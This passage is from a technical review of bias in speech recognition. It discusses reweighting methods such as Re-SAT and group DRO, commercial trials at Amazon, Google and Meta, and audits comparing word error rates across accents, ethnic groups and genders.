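Group DRO requires a group label for each training recording. A cruder approach needs no group labels and increases the weight of recordings with a high loss, in the hope that they come from speakers whose speech the model recognizes poorly. But noise or a wrong transcript can also cause a high loss, and giving such recordings extra weight teaches the model nothing useful.

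Kim, Chae and colleagues (2023), in *Debiased Automatic Speech Recognition for Dysarthric Speech via Sample Reweighting*, test whether each recording helps with the hard ones before giving it more weight. They call the method Re-SAT. It starts each training step with a batch of 32 recordings and picks out the four with the highest losses. For each of the 32 recordings, the program makes a trial update of the model on that recording alone and measures how the losses of the four hard ones change. The recording's "affinity" is the average of

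1 − (loss after the trial update) / (loss before it)

over the four. If a trial update lowers two hard recordings' losses from 2.0 to 1.9 and from 4.0 to 3.9, their terms are 0.05 and 0.025. A recording that makes the hard ones worse gets a negative score.

The program then ranks the 32 recordings by affinity, undoes the trial updates, and trains on the whole batch, giving higher-ranked recordings more weight. The weight at rank r is proportional to e^(4 × (32 − r) / 31), so the top recording counts about 55 times as much as the bottom one, and the top half of the batch gets 89% of the weight. Using ranks keeps the weights stable when the scores change in size during training.

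The test doesn't fully solve the problem of bad recordings. A trial update on a hard recording nearly always lowers that recording's own loss, and this reduction is one of the four terms in the formula. A recording with a wrong transcript can therefore get a high score partly because of this term.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest English version of Whisper on UASpeech, which contains recordings of single words read by 15 people with dysarthria and 13 without it. They compared Re-SAT with ordinary training, ranking by loss alone, and Just Train Twice, an existing method that increases the weight of recordings a model gets wrong early in training, here by a factor of 25.

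| Speakers | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Ranking by loss | Re-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria, very low intelligibility | 54.7% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 48.1% |
| Dysarthria, low | 19.2% | 23.4% | 17.8% | 17.1% |
| Dysarthria, middle | 13.6% | 13.4% | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| Dysarthria, high | 6.4% | 7.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| No dysarthria | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Re-SAT had the lowest WER for every group, including people without dysarthria. Across all speakers with dysarthria, it lowered WER from 21.5% to 19.1%. Ranking recordings by loss alone lowered it to 20.2%, so a little over half of the gain came from favouring hard recordings and the rest from the affinity test. Just Train Twice lowered WER for the people who are hardest to understand but raised the overall WER, probably because it kept the same heavy weights throughout training.

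These results come from an easy task in which the same people read the same 155 common words in both the training and test recordings. The results don't show whether Re-SAT would help with a new speaker or a new sentence. With 16 hard recordings per batch instead of four, WER for speakers with dysarthria rose to 22.2%, worse than with ordinary training. Kim and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen four based on the test results.

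The Re-SAT paper also doesn't report how much computation the method adds, but a rough estimate is possible from its description. Each step needs 32 trial updates and 128 extra calculations of the loss on hard recordings. If computing a gradient takes about three times as much work as computing a loss, Re-SAT needs more than three times the arithmetic of ordinary training. The trial updates also produce 32 different versions of the model, which makes it harder to process a batch in parallel. This is manageable for a network with 39 million parameters but a serious burden for one with two billion. For comparison, CTC-DRO added 1.3% to training time in the one-hour experiments.

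### Keeping the weights close to equal

A more recent paper, *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), applies group DRO to pre-training without group labels. During pre-training, the network predicts code numbers for hidden stretches of sound. The numbers come from randomly generated codebooks, some of which make better training targets than others. Khan, Cui and colleagues used four codebooks at once and treated each as a group. Every recording therefore belonged to all four groups, so the weights couldn't favour any speaker directly.

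Khan and colleagues pre-trained on 8,122 hours of audiobooks in five languages and fine-tuned a separate recogniser for each language. With equal weights on the four codebooks, the average WER was 8.9%. With group DRO, all the weight went to the codebook with the highest loss, and the average rose to 9.1%. They then added a penalty of strength λ for moving away from equal weights, which makes the best weights proportional to e^(loss / λ). At one point in training, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 gave weights between 0.23 and 0.28. The average WER was 8.4% with λ at 1, and 8.6% with λ at 0.5 or 1.5.

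Portuguese, which had only 161 hours, improved from 18.9% to 17.7%. This relative gain is about the same as those for German and Spanish, so the method improved pre-training in general but did little to close the gap between languages.

In both CTC-DRO and the accent study, pure group DRO often did worse than equal or natural weights, while versions that limit how much weight one group can take did better. CTC-DRO limits the weight by smoothing, Khan and colleagues by a penalty, and Swain and colleagues by keeping the ordinary average loss as part of the objective. All three compromise between the average and the worst group. Lin and colleagues describe a fairness measure with an explicit setting for this compromise, called aversion to inequality, which ranges from counting everyone equally to counting only the worst-off group.

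### Would a tuned fixed weight do as well?

Changing the weights during training can, in principle, produce models that no fixed weights can. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, meaning its graph has a single valley, the group DRO solution is among the best solutions for some set of fixed weights. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, whose losses have many valleys. In a toy example with two data points, the lowest achievable loss on the worse point is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model where that loss is 1.0. Even when good fixed weights exist, finding them can be as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

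In experiments on images and text, group DRO was more accurate on the worst group than upsampling to equal shares, by 3.4 percentage points for bird photographs, 5.6 for hair colour and 12.9 for sentence pairs. But equal shares are only one choice of fixed weights, and on the sentence pairs, shares between natural and equal might have done much better.

None of the researchers working on speech searched for the best fixed weights, so their experiments don't show whether weights set by the training algorithm would do better. Bartelds and colleagues used an hour of speech per language, so their baseline was a balanced mix. Khan and colleagues also compared their method with equal weights, and Swain and colleagues compared theirs with natural proportions. Kim and colleagues report only one fixed multiplier, 25.

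The adaptive methods also need tuning. For each set and network, Bartelds and colleagues tried six combinations of η and α. On held-out speech from set 5, XLS-R's error on Japanese ranged from 77.1% with the best combination to 127.7% with the worst. They could have used the same number of runs to test six fixed weights for Japanese. CTC-DRO kept Japanese among the two most heavily weighted languages throughout training, so a constant extra weight might have achieved much of the gain. Training again with each language's weight fixed at its average from a CTC-DRO run would test this directly.

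Until someone runs that comparison, the main argument for adaptive weights is convenience. A developer who wants to favour one group can try a handful of fixed weights, as Tobin and colleagues did. Searching over separate weights for 18 languages is impractical, but the power rule that multilingual developers already use has only one exponent to tune. None of these studies compares an adaptive method with that rule.

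## Trials in the training of commercial voice assistants

Companies that run voice assistants handle far more speech than any public corpus holds, but they seldom know who is speaking, and privacy rules often stop them from finding out. To give the worst-served users more weight in training, they must first identify those users' recordings. Researchers at Amazon, Google and Meta have published trials of several ways to do this, but none report putting the resulting model into a product.

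### Finding the worst-served users

In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tried two methods on recordings from Amazon's assistant. One used the location of the device. They matched ZIP codes (US postal areas) with census data and, for each census category, selected the ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to it. They then kept the category with the largest shortfall in confidence, the recogniser's estimate of how likely its transcript is to be correct. This category, which they don't name, covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes and about 1% of 4.5 million hours of speech.

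The other method used only the voice. A neural network turned the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant, into a list of numbers describing how the speaker sounds. A clustering program sorted the speakers into 50 clusters, and the researchers selected the 10% of clusters with the lowest confidence.

With an older type of recogniser, the ZIP-code group had a WER 41.7% higher than everyone else's and made up 0.8% of the population studied. The voice-cluster group had a WER 65.0% higher and made up 10%. Dheram and colleagues conclude that clustering is better at finding disparities. But part of its advantage comes from how they chose the groups, since they picked these clusters for their low confidence, while the ZIP-code group was a whole census category. They also used different test data for the two methods and didn't analyse who was in the clusters. Wake-word recordings capture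 the room and the microphone as well as the voice, so some of these speakers may simply live in noisy homes.

A later test on public data suggests that clustering does help to find useful speech. In Koudounas and colleagues' experiment with voice commands, choosing the extra recordings by cluster lowered the share of misunderstood commands from 8.4% to 7.1%, whereas choosing them at random raised it to 9.2%.

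### More speech or a group label

Dheram and colleagues tried to reduce the gap only for the ZIP-code group. They started from a small recogniser with 39 million parameters, trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. The last two columns give the relative change in WER:

| Training | Group's share of training data | Relative WER gap | Worst-served group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
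| Baseline | 0.8% | 56.3% | – | – |
| More of the group's speech | 9.0% | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Group label | 0.8% | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 9.0% | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

For the second row, which they call "oversampling", they used new recordings from the 431 ZIP codes, transcribed by a stronger "teacher" recogniser, instead of repeating recordings they already had. The trial therefore doesn't isolate the effect of weight, because the group's share, the variety of its speech and probably the total amount of data all changed. If they removed nothing, they must have enlarged the training set by about 9% and given the model 12 times as much of the group's speech. A second model trained with the same amount of machine-transcribed speech from random users would have shown how much of the gain came from the group's own recordings.

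A 5% improvement is small for 12 times the data. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, with an exponent of 0.5, that much data cuts the error term that depends on the group's own data by about 70%. A 5% improvement would then mean that this term accounted for only about 7% of the group's errors at the start, while the gap accounted for 36%. By this rough estimate, scarcity of data explains about a fifth of the gap. The estimate treats machine transcripts as equal to human ones, so it may understate how much well-transcribed speech could help.

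The group label worked better and needed no new recordings. Like the dialect labels in Google's earlier voice-search experiment, it gives the model the speaker's group, so this information must be available whenever someone speaks to the assistant, not just during training. Other users' WER rose by the same 1.6% with the label alone, so the added speech probably did not cause the increase.

Dheram and colleagues expected the label to work even better with more of the group's speech. It didn't, and they suspect the reason is that ZIP codes are a poor guide to how people talk. When they trained a classifier to recognise the group by sound, it assigned only 40% of the added recordings to the group. If the classifier was right, the label was often applied to speech that didn't sound like the group's. But the 40% figure depends on the strict threshold they chose. The test set also held only two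 hours of the group's speech, so the difference between gaps of 38.5% and 40.0% may be due to chance.

### Human transcribers disagree more too

Three people independently transcribed each recording in Amazon's test data. If at least two of them agreed, their version became the reference transcript. Otherwise, a fourth person chose one of the three versions or wrote a new one.

| Speakers | All three agree | Two agree | None agree |
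|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served ZIP codes | 40.5% | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| All other ZIP codes | 51.0% | 32.2% | 16.9% |
| Worst-served voice clusters | 53.5% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| All other voice clusters | 63.6% | 24.6% | 11.8% |

Dheram and colleagues calculate that two randomly chosen transcribers are 35.1% more likely to disagree about speech from the ZIP-code group than about speech from everyone else. The calculation seems to contain an error. When one of three transcribers dissents, two of the three possible pairs disagree, as the researchers' formula states, but the figures in their tables are calculated as if only one pair did. The formula as written gives a 48% chance of disagreement for the ZIP-code group and 38% for everyone else, a relative difference of 26%. For the voice clusters, the corresponding figures are 37% and 28%.

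The disagreement matters because WER counts every difference from the reference transcript as the recogniser's error. Suppose a recogniser gets 8% of words wrong for each of two groups, but the reference transcripts are wrong for 1% of one group's words and 3% of the other's. If the errors fall on different words, the measured WERs are about 9% and 11%, a relative gap of 22%, even though the recogniser is equally accurate for both groups. More training data can't remove the part of a gap that comes from reference errors. Errors in the human transcripts used for training do further damage because the model learns from them, and a teacher model that learned from them can pass them on.

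Nobody has measured how large this effect is at Amazon. Transcribers can disagree without causing an error, since the fourth transcriber may choose correctly, and people can disagree about how to spell a name they all heard clearly. Dheram and colleagues suggest that transcribers may be unfamiliar with the group's speech. Lin and colleagues cite other research in which transcribers were less accurate with accents they didn't share. If unfamiliarity is the cause here, hiring transcribers from the group could improve both the training data and the test without new recordings.

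### Tuning for the regions with the most errors

Another Amazon team, Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues (2022), used location in finer detail in *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation*. Their program repeatedly split the map of the United States in two, by longitude or latitude, choosing whichever split gave the larger difference in WER. It stopped before any region had fewer than 1,500 devices, which left 126 regions.

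They trained a recogniser on 10,000 hours of speech from random users, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 hours from the 35 regions with the highest WERs. To protect everyone else, they used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that matter for general speech:

loss = loss on the new speech + (λ/2) × sum over all parameters of F × (new value − old value)²

F is a parameter's average squared gradient on general speech, a measure of how sensitive the original model's loss is to that parameter. With λ at 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if its F is 10 but only 0.0005 if its F is 0.1. The model can therefore adapt to the new regions mainly by changing parameters that have little effect on its loss on general speech.

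Trinh and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on 20,000 hours each, adding either the speech from the high-error regions or the same amount of random speech to the original 10,000 hours. All changes in the table are relative to the original model, and a minus sign means fewer errors:

| Training | Highest regional WER | Lowest regional WER | Average of regions | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
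| Fine-tuned on high-error regions | −2.9% | −4.6% | −0.9% | −1.1% |
| The same, with EWC | −3.2% | −5.8% | −1.1% | −1.3% |
| From scratch, high-error regions added | −2.3% | +0.2% | −1.2% | −1.0% |
| From scratch, random speech added | −0.9% | −7.3% | −2.3% | −2.1% |

EWC made little difference. Ordinary fine-tuning had already improved overall WER, so EWC had no general loss of accuracy to prevent. This may be because the original training data included the high-error regions and the researchers fine-tuned in small steps. The test set had 125 hours of speech, about an hour per region, so chance could easily produce a difference between 2.9% and 3.2% in the worst region.

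The two models trained from scratch allow a comparison between targeted and random extra data, which Dheram and colleagues' trial lacks. Adding speech from high-error regions lowered the highest regional WER more than twice as much as adding random speech did, but random speech lowered overall WER about twice as much. Some of the benefit of adding speech from the worst-served regions therefore comes from having more data, and a developer who takes all the extra data from those regions gives up some accuracy elsewhere.

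### What Amazon's relative figures hide

Neither Amazon paper gives absolute WERs, but one simple set of numbers fits every relative figure from Dheram and colleagues' trial. In this reconstruction, WER starts at 10.0% for the worst-served group and 6.4% for everyone else. The group's WER falls to 9.5% with more speech, 9.0% with the label and 9.1% with both, while everyone else's rises to 6.5% in all three cases. The reconstruction is uncertain because doubling all these numbers fits equally well. If it is right, the 1.6% loss for other users is a change of 0.1 points, the smallest that can appear in figures rounded to one decimal place, and the true loss could be close to zero.

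In the regional trial, the lowest regional WER fell by 5.8% with EWC and the highest by 3.2%, so the relative gap between them grew. The absolute gap shrank only if the highest WER was more than 1.8 times the lowest, but Trinh and colleagues don't report either WER.

The recordings are private, so nobody else can repeat the trials, calculate confidence intervals or check the transcripts. Dheram and colleagues also don't name the census category, so outsiders can't test another recogniser on comparable speakers or ask those speakers whether the assistant works better for them.

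### African American English in Google's voice search

In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (2023), Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google used location and the sound of the voice to find voice-search queries in African American English, a variety with its own pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar that over 30 million people speak daily. They had only about 43 hours of labelled examples, from interviews and YouTube. They trained a classifier on these and on recordings of other varieties, then ran it on untranscribed queries from southern regions where African American English is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas.

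The classifier picked out 2.8 million southern queries and 5.6 million urban ones, equal to 1.8% of the original untranscribed training data. A teacher with 600 million parameters transcribed them, and the researchers fine-tuned a recogniser with 120 million parameters on the result. Human transcribers supplied the reference transcripts for the tests. The main test used southern queries for African American English, and the city test used queries from the 70 metropolitan areas:

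| Fine-tuning data | Main test: mainstream | Main test: African American | City test: mainstream | City test: African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Southern and urban queries | 5.2% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Urban queries only | 5.4% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Southern queries only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

On the main test, WER fell by 0.5 percentage points for African American English without rising for mainstream speakers. The relative gap fell from 25.0% to 15.4%. Garg and colleagues report this as a 38.5% reduction, but because they round the WERs to one decimal place, the true reduction could be from about 25% to 50%. On the city test, the relative gap fell by only 15%, from 53.5% to 45.4%, and mainstream WER rose by 0.1 percentage points.

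The learning rate also mattered. Tripling it raised WER on the main test to 5.3% for mainstream speakers and 6.2% for speakers of African American English.

The southern queries alone gave the smallest gap, 10.9%, partly because mainstream WER rose to 5.5%. Using all the queries gave a lower WER for both groups, so more data did help, although Garg and colleagues take the small gap as evidence that careful selection matters more than the amount of data. The results give more modest support for selecting queries by location. On the main test, the southern queries helped speakers of African American English more than a set of urban queries twice as large, but on the city test the choice between southern and urban queries made no difference to these speakers.

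Speakers of different varieties may also search for different things, which could make one group's words harder to recognise. Garg and colleagues therefore compared only two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both groups' queries. On these, WER fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for African American English and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for mainstream speakers. The model evidently got better at recognising sounds, not just at predicting likely words. The test is small, however. If each group contributed all 2,567 phrases, the 0.3-point drop amounts to about 15 to 23 words.

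A more serious concern is that the classifier found only 30.6% of the African American English queries in the full labelled set, compared with 94.7% in a check of 100 queries. It may have picked mainly the speakers whose speech differs most from mainstream English. The same classifier chose the test recordings, so the gains may not extend to everyone else who speaks the variety. Garg and colleagues leave that question for future work. They also don't say whether one person's queries could appear in both the training and test data.

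### Mining Indian-accented speech

Garg and colleagues didn't compare their model with one fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen queries, so part of their gain may come from extra training of any kind. Kim, Lu and colleagues, also at Google, made that comparison for Indian accents in *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024). They took a recogniser trained on audiobooks and fine-tuned it on similar numbers of YouTube recordings, chosen in different ways. They selected the accented speech with a classifier they had trained using group DRO so that it would also recognise rarer accents.

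| YouTube speech used for fine-tuning | WER, Indian accents | WER, US accents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 24.2% |
| Random, with Indian accents removed | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Random | 15.2% | 11.9% |
| Indian accents, found by clustering | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| Indian accents, found by the classifier | 13.7% | 11.9% |

Choosing Indian-accented speech lowered WER by 1.5 points compared with choosing at random. WER did not rise for American speakers, partly because the researchers mixed American recordings from Common Voice into the fine-tuning data to prevent this. Choosing speech by clustering gave about half the improvement, although the model used for clustering was trained without any labelled examples of Indian accents.

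Most of the improvement, however, came from training on speech without Indian accents, which accounted for 20.6 of the 23.1 points by which the best model lowered WER for Indian speakers. The starting model was weak, and much of this gain probably reflects the move from audiobooks to more varied recordings. A recogniser already trained on a broad pool would gain less from general speech, so the remaining 2.5 points would be relatively more important.

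Kim and colleagues also found that accent labels based on where people live can be wrong. They listened to a sample of recordings that were labeled as US but that the model had classified as Indian-accented, and every one sounded closer to an Indian accent than an American one.

### Meta's voice clusters

In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition Through Unsupervised Clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) trained a speech recogniser at Meta using clusters of similar voices, because they couldn't use ZIP codes or demographic labels, or give the model descriptions of individual voices. They cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into ten-second pieces, sorted these into 50 clusters by the sound of the voice, and gave the recogniser each piece's cluster number during training. For a tenth of the pieces, they replaced the number with "unknown". The label is always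 "unknown" when someone uses the system, so nobody has to analyse the user's voice to find its cluster.

They tested the model on 48,000 voice commands from 867 people who had described themselves:

| Speakers | WER without clusters | WER with clusters | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, southern US | 7.42% | 6.86% | −7.5% |
| Native, outside the US | 11.16% | 10.36% | −7.2% |
| Native, northeastern US | 7.25% | 6.90% | −4.8% |
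| Non-native | 8.52% | 8.44% | −0.9% |
| White | 6.15% | 5.79% | −5.9% |
| Black or African American | 8.65% | 8.31% | −3.9% |
| South Asian | 8.66% | 8.62% | −0.5% |

WER fell for every group, but this is better evidence that the recogniser became more accurate than that it became fairer. The absolute gap between Black and white speakers stayed at 2.5 percentage points, and the relative gap grew from 41% to 44%. WER barely fell for non-native and South Asian speakers. On a separate set of recorded conversations, men's WER was much higher than women's and fell from 17.5% to 15.6%, while women's barely changed.

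Supplying the correct cluster number during use would have lowered WER by another 5% relative on average, but Veliche and Fung left it out for privacy and speed.

Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023), a blog post about the work, gives the overall gain as 10%. The published WERs for men and women imply gains of about 4% on voice commands and 7% on conversations, so it is unclear where the 10% comes from. Meta wrote that it was still exploring how to use the method in its products. It also released about 27,000 commands from 595 paid volunteers, along with how the speakers described themselves. Outsiders can use these to test their own recognisers, but they can't repeat Meta's training.

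### Trials at two European companies in 2026

Some developers avoid identifying groups at all. In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica altered the frequencies in training recordings to stop a wake-word detector from relying on features linked to sex, age or accent. One such method cut their measure of disparity by 40% for sex, 84% for age and 40% for accent. But the test had only 47 speakers, and detecting one phrase is much simpler than transcribing speech.

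The British bank NatWest fine-tuned two public recognisers on its own recordings of customers' questions in various British accents. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) tested the recognisers on 2,919 spoken questions about money from 90 people. The table gives WERs averaged over clean recordings and five kinds of simulated noise or distortion. "Other British" combines Northern Irish, Welsh and several English regional accents.

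| Model | Southern English | Scottish | Other British | Non-British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 17.4% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 15.8% | 15.2% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| Parakeet | 16.7% | 15.5% | 18.2% | 16.2% |
| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 16.7% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR, not fine-tuned | 11.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

Fine-tuning Nemotron lowered WER for all four groups and narrowed the absolute gap between the best and worst from 2.3 to 1.5 points. On clean recordings, the assistant also chose exactly the right action for 78.2% of questions, up from 75.5%. The same procedure helped Parakeet much less. The "other British" group gained 1.1 points, but speakers with non-British accents lost 0.4.

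Haq and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training data rather than model design. Their trial can't show this, because the new recordings also taught the models banking vocabulary and the sound of telephone lines, and the researchers don't report how many hours of recordings they used. Qwen3-ASR, a general recogniser with almost three times as many parameters, had a lower WER for every group without training on any of the bank's recordings. It did this by processing each recording as a whole. When the researchers fed it speech in one-second pieces, as a live assistant would need, its WER for Scottish speakers rose from 11.4% to 22.2%, while no other group's rose by more than 2.6 percentage points.

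## Audits of released speech recognisers

The best-known audit of commercial speech recognisers is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020). They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, after matching the recordings by age, gender and length. The five systems' average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) and Apple's the highest (45% and 23%). Average error rates were highest for Black men (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%).

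The systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers', if we count a transcript as useless when more than half its words are wrong.

Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker said the same short phrase word for word. WER was still about twice as high for Black speakers, so differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain the gap. They concluded that the systems struggled with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the training data had too little speech from Black people, though they couldn't test this cause from outside the companies.

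The gap also varied by place. The median word error rate for Black speakers was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, 31% in Washington, DC, and 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Rochester speakers used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English and Princeville speakers the most. But the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape, and all the white speakers lived in California, so equipment and region may account for part of the difference.

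Developers have since pooled far more speech, including 680,000 hours for the first version of Whisper. If larger pools are enough to close the gaps in error rates between groups of speakers, those gaps should be smaller in newer recognisers.

### Sixteen recognisers in four years

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual. They used eight datasets of accented English from four corpora: the Speech Accent Archive, L2-ARCTIC, ALLSSTAR and OpenSLR83, which covers British and Irish accents. For each dataset, they subtracted the WER of a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, from the WER of the accent with the highest average.

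The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, L2-ARCTIC and OpenSLR83. In L2-ARCTIC, the model that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In OpenSLR83, the gap grew again with the latest releases and ended at 9.2 points, about its average for the whole period.

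Some new systems were much worse than earlier ones for particular speakers:

| Newer system | Earlier system | Speakers | Rise in WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS (May 2023) | Whisper | Nkore speakers from Uganda, second sentence list | 65 points |
| MMS | Whisper | Nkore speakers, first sentence list | 45 points |
| MMS | Whisper | Korean speakers, one set passage | 18 points |
| Omnilingual (November 2025) | Canary-Qwen | Korean speakers, unscripted | 15.4 points |
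| Omnilingual | Chirp 3 | Irish speakers | 5.7 points |

Metzger and colleagues also looked at every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. On the second sentence list, the error rate rose by an average of 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 points for mainstream Americans. The average rise was larger for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six.

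They blame the tests that developers choose. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports used a dataset that deliberately covers several accents. The reports on MMS and Omnilingual included no such evaluation, so Meta could easily have missed these reversals.

The study shows that a newer recogniser isn't necessarily fairer, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of scale. The systems come from eight organisations with different aims. Meta, for example, built MMS to cover more languages, not to improve English recognition. With 16 systems, a rank correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about 0.5 to reach statistical significance, so the test could miss a moderate decline in the gap. Four of the datasets are parts of one corpus. In another dataset, the unscripted part of L2-ARCTIC, the American control is a single recording by one of the researchers.

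### The ratio of worst to best group

Comparing different sizes of the same recogniser comes closer to isolating the effect of scale. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a benchmark of nine public models. Five of them generate transcripts with a language model pretrained on text. That text is mostly standard written English, so these recognisers might transcribe speakers of other varieties less accurately.

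The researchers measured WER by accent on Common Voice and by ethnicity on Fair-Speech, the voice commands that Meta released with speakers' descriptions of themselves. Their measure of fairness is

ratio = highest WER of any group / lowest WER of any group

They count only groups with at least 50 recordings. A ratio of 1 means that all groups have the same WER.

| Model | Ethnicity: highest and lowest WER | Ethnicity ratio | Accent: highest and lowest WER | Accent ratio |
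|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6%, 4.6% | 4.04 | 20.3%, 6.3% | 3.23 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4%, 3.8% | 3.28 | 13.2%, 4.2% | 3.15 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2%, 3.3% | 3.13 | 19.0%, 3.6% | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0%, 3.0% | 3.68 | 11.1%, 4.1% | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5%, 2.8% | 3.03 | 8.0%, 4.4% | 1.82 |
| Granite 2B | 13.4%, 5.3% | 2.53 | 10.4%, 3.1% | 3.30 |
| Granite 8B | 12.1%, 5.3% | 2.28 | 16.1%, 4.3% | 3.74 |

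The ethnicity ratio fell with model size in all three families, but the accent ratio fell only for Qwen3-ASR. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group with all nine models. The language-model decoders didn't widen the gap between ethnic groups. Their ethnicity ratios ranged from 2.28 to 3.68, compared with 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper.

Whisper's accent ratio jumped because large-v3 added words nobody had said when it transcribed Indian-accented speech. These insertions came to 9.6% of the words spoken, against 1.5% for the medium version, and 43% of them were loops in which the model repeated a phrase. Substituted words fell from 10.0% to 8.3%, so large-v3 was better at recognising the accent. If large-v3 had matched the medium version's insertion rate, its WER for Indian accents would have been about 11%, and the ratio would have been about 3.6, set by African accents. Only 511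 recordings were Indian-accented, so a few long loops may have caused much of the rise.

Like any relative gap, the ratio can stay high even when errors fall for every group. Between Whisper small and large-v3, the absolute gap between Black speakers and the best-served ethnic group halved, from 14.0 to 6.9 points, but the ratio fell by less than a quarter. Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, if the exponents are 0.5 and the floor is zero, a pool 100 times as large with the same proportions divides every group's loss by 10. The absolute gap also shrinks to a tenth, but the ratio doesn't change.

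### Two tests of the same model

Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) had also tested Whisper small in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, the paper that introduced Fair-Speech. They report a WER of 4.5% for white speakers, while Ginjala and colleagues report 10.5% for the same model and dataset. For Black speakers, the two papers' results are close (17.0% and 18.6%). Different settings or rules for cleaning up the text may explain the differences.

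The discrepancy casts doubt on Ginjala and colleagues' conclusion that scaling Whisper narrowed the gap between Black and white speakers. They report WERs of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers with large-v3, but the figure for white speakers may be inflated, because Veliche and colleagues found 9.5% and 4.0% with the previous version, large-v2. The fall in the ethnicity ratio is more reliable, because it depends on Asian speakers, whose WER with Whisper small is similar in both papers.

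Veliche and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence that a larger pool of training data can narrow gaps between groups. They compared a Meta model trained on 29,800 hours of video with one trained on more than two million hours, most of which other models had transcribed. WER fell from 14.2% to 4.9% for Black speakers and from 6.3% to 4.0% for white speakers. The ratio of the highest to the lowest WER among ethnic groups fell from 2.26 to 1.45. Among income groups, that ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.61, although WER fell for every group.

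The second model also had nearly six times as many parameters, so data alone may not explain the improvement. The size of the remaining gap is also uncertain. In a regression that allows for differences between individual speakers, Black speakers' WER with the larger model was about twice white speakers', but the plain averages differ by a factor of only 1.2. Veliche and colleagues don't explain why the two estimates differ.

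### Why men do worse on Fair-Speech

Several newer models make about twice as many errors on men's speech as on women's in Fair-Speech, but not in Common Voice:

| Model | Fair-Speech: women | Fair-Speech: men | Common Voice: women | Common Voice: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 3.6% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 3.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.6% | 9.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
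| Granite 8B | 6.4% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 10.7% |

Scarcity of data is an unlikely explanation, since men are seldom underrepresented in speech collections. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that Fair-Speech reveals differences in how people sound because everyone reads the same sentences. But Veliche and colleagues report that the speakers used their own words to answer broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song.

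Some of the gaps between groups in Fair-Speech arise because speakers' traits overlap. Most of the recordings from Black speakers are by men, so higher WERs for Black speakers also raise men's average WER. When Herron and colleagues tested three older models and compared only speakers who matched on every other recorded trait, the gaps by gender and age disappeared, but Black speakers still had higher WERs. Overlap also explains why native English speakers seemed to have higher WERs than non-native speakers, because among native speakers, only Black speakers had unusually high WERs.

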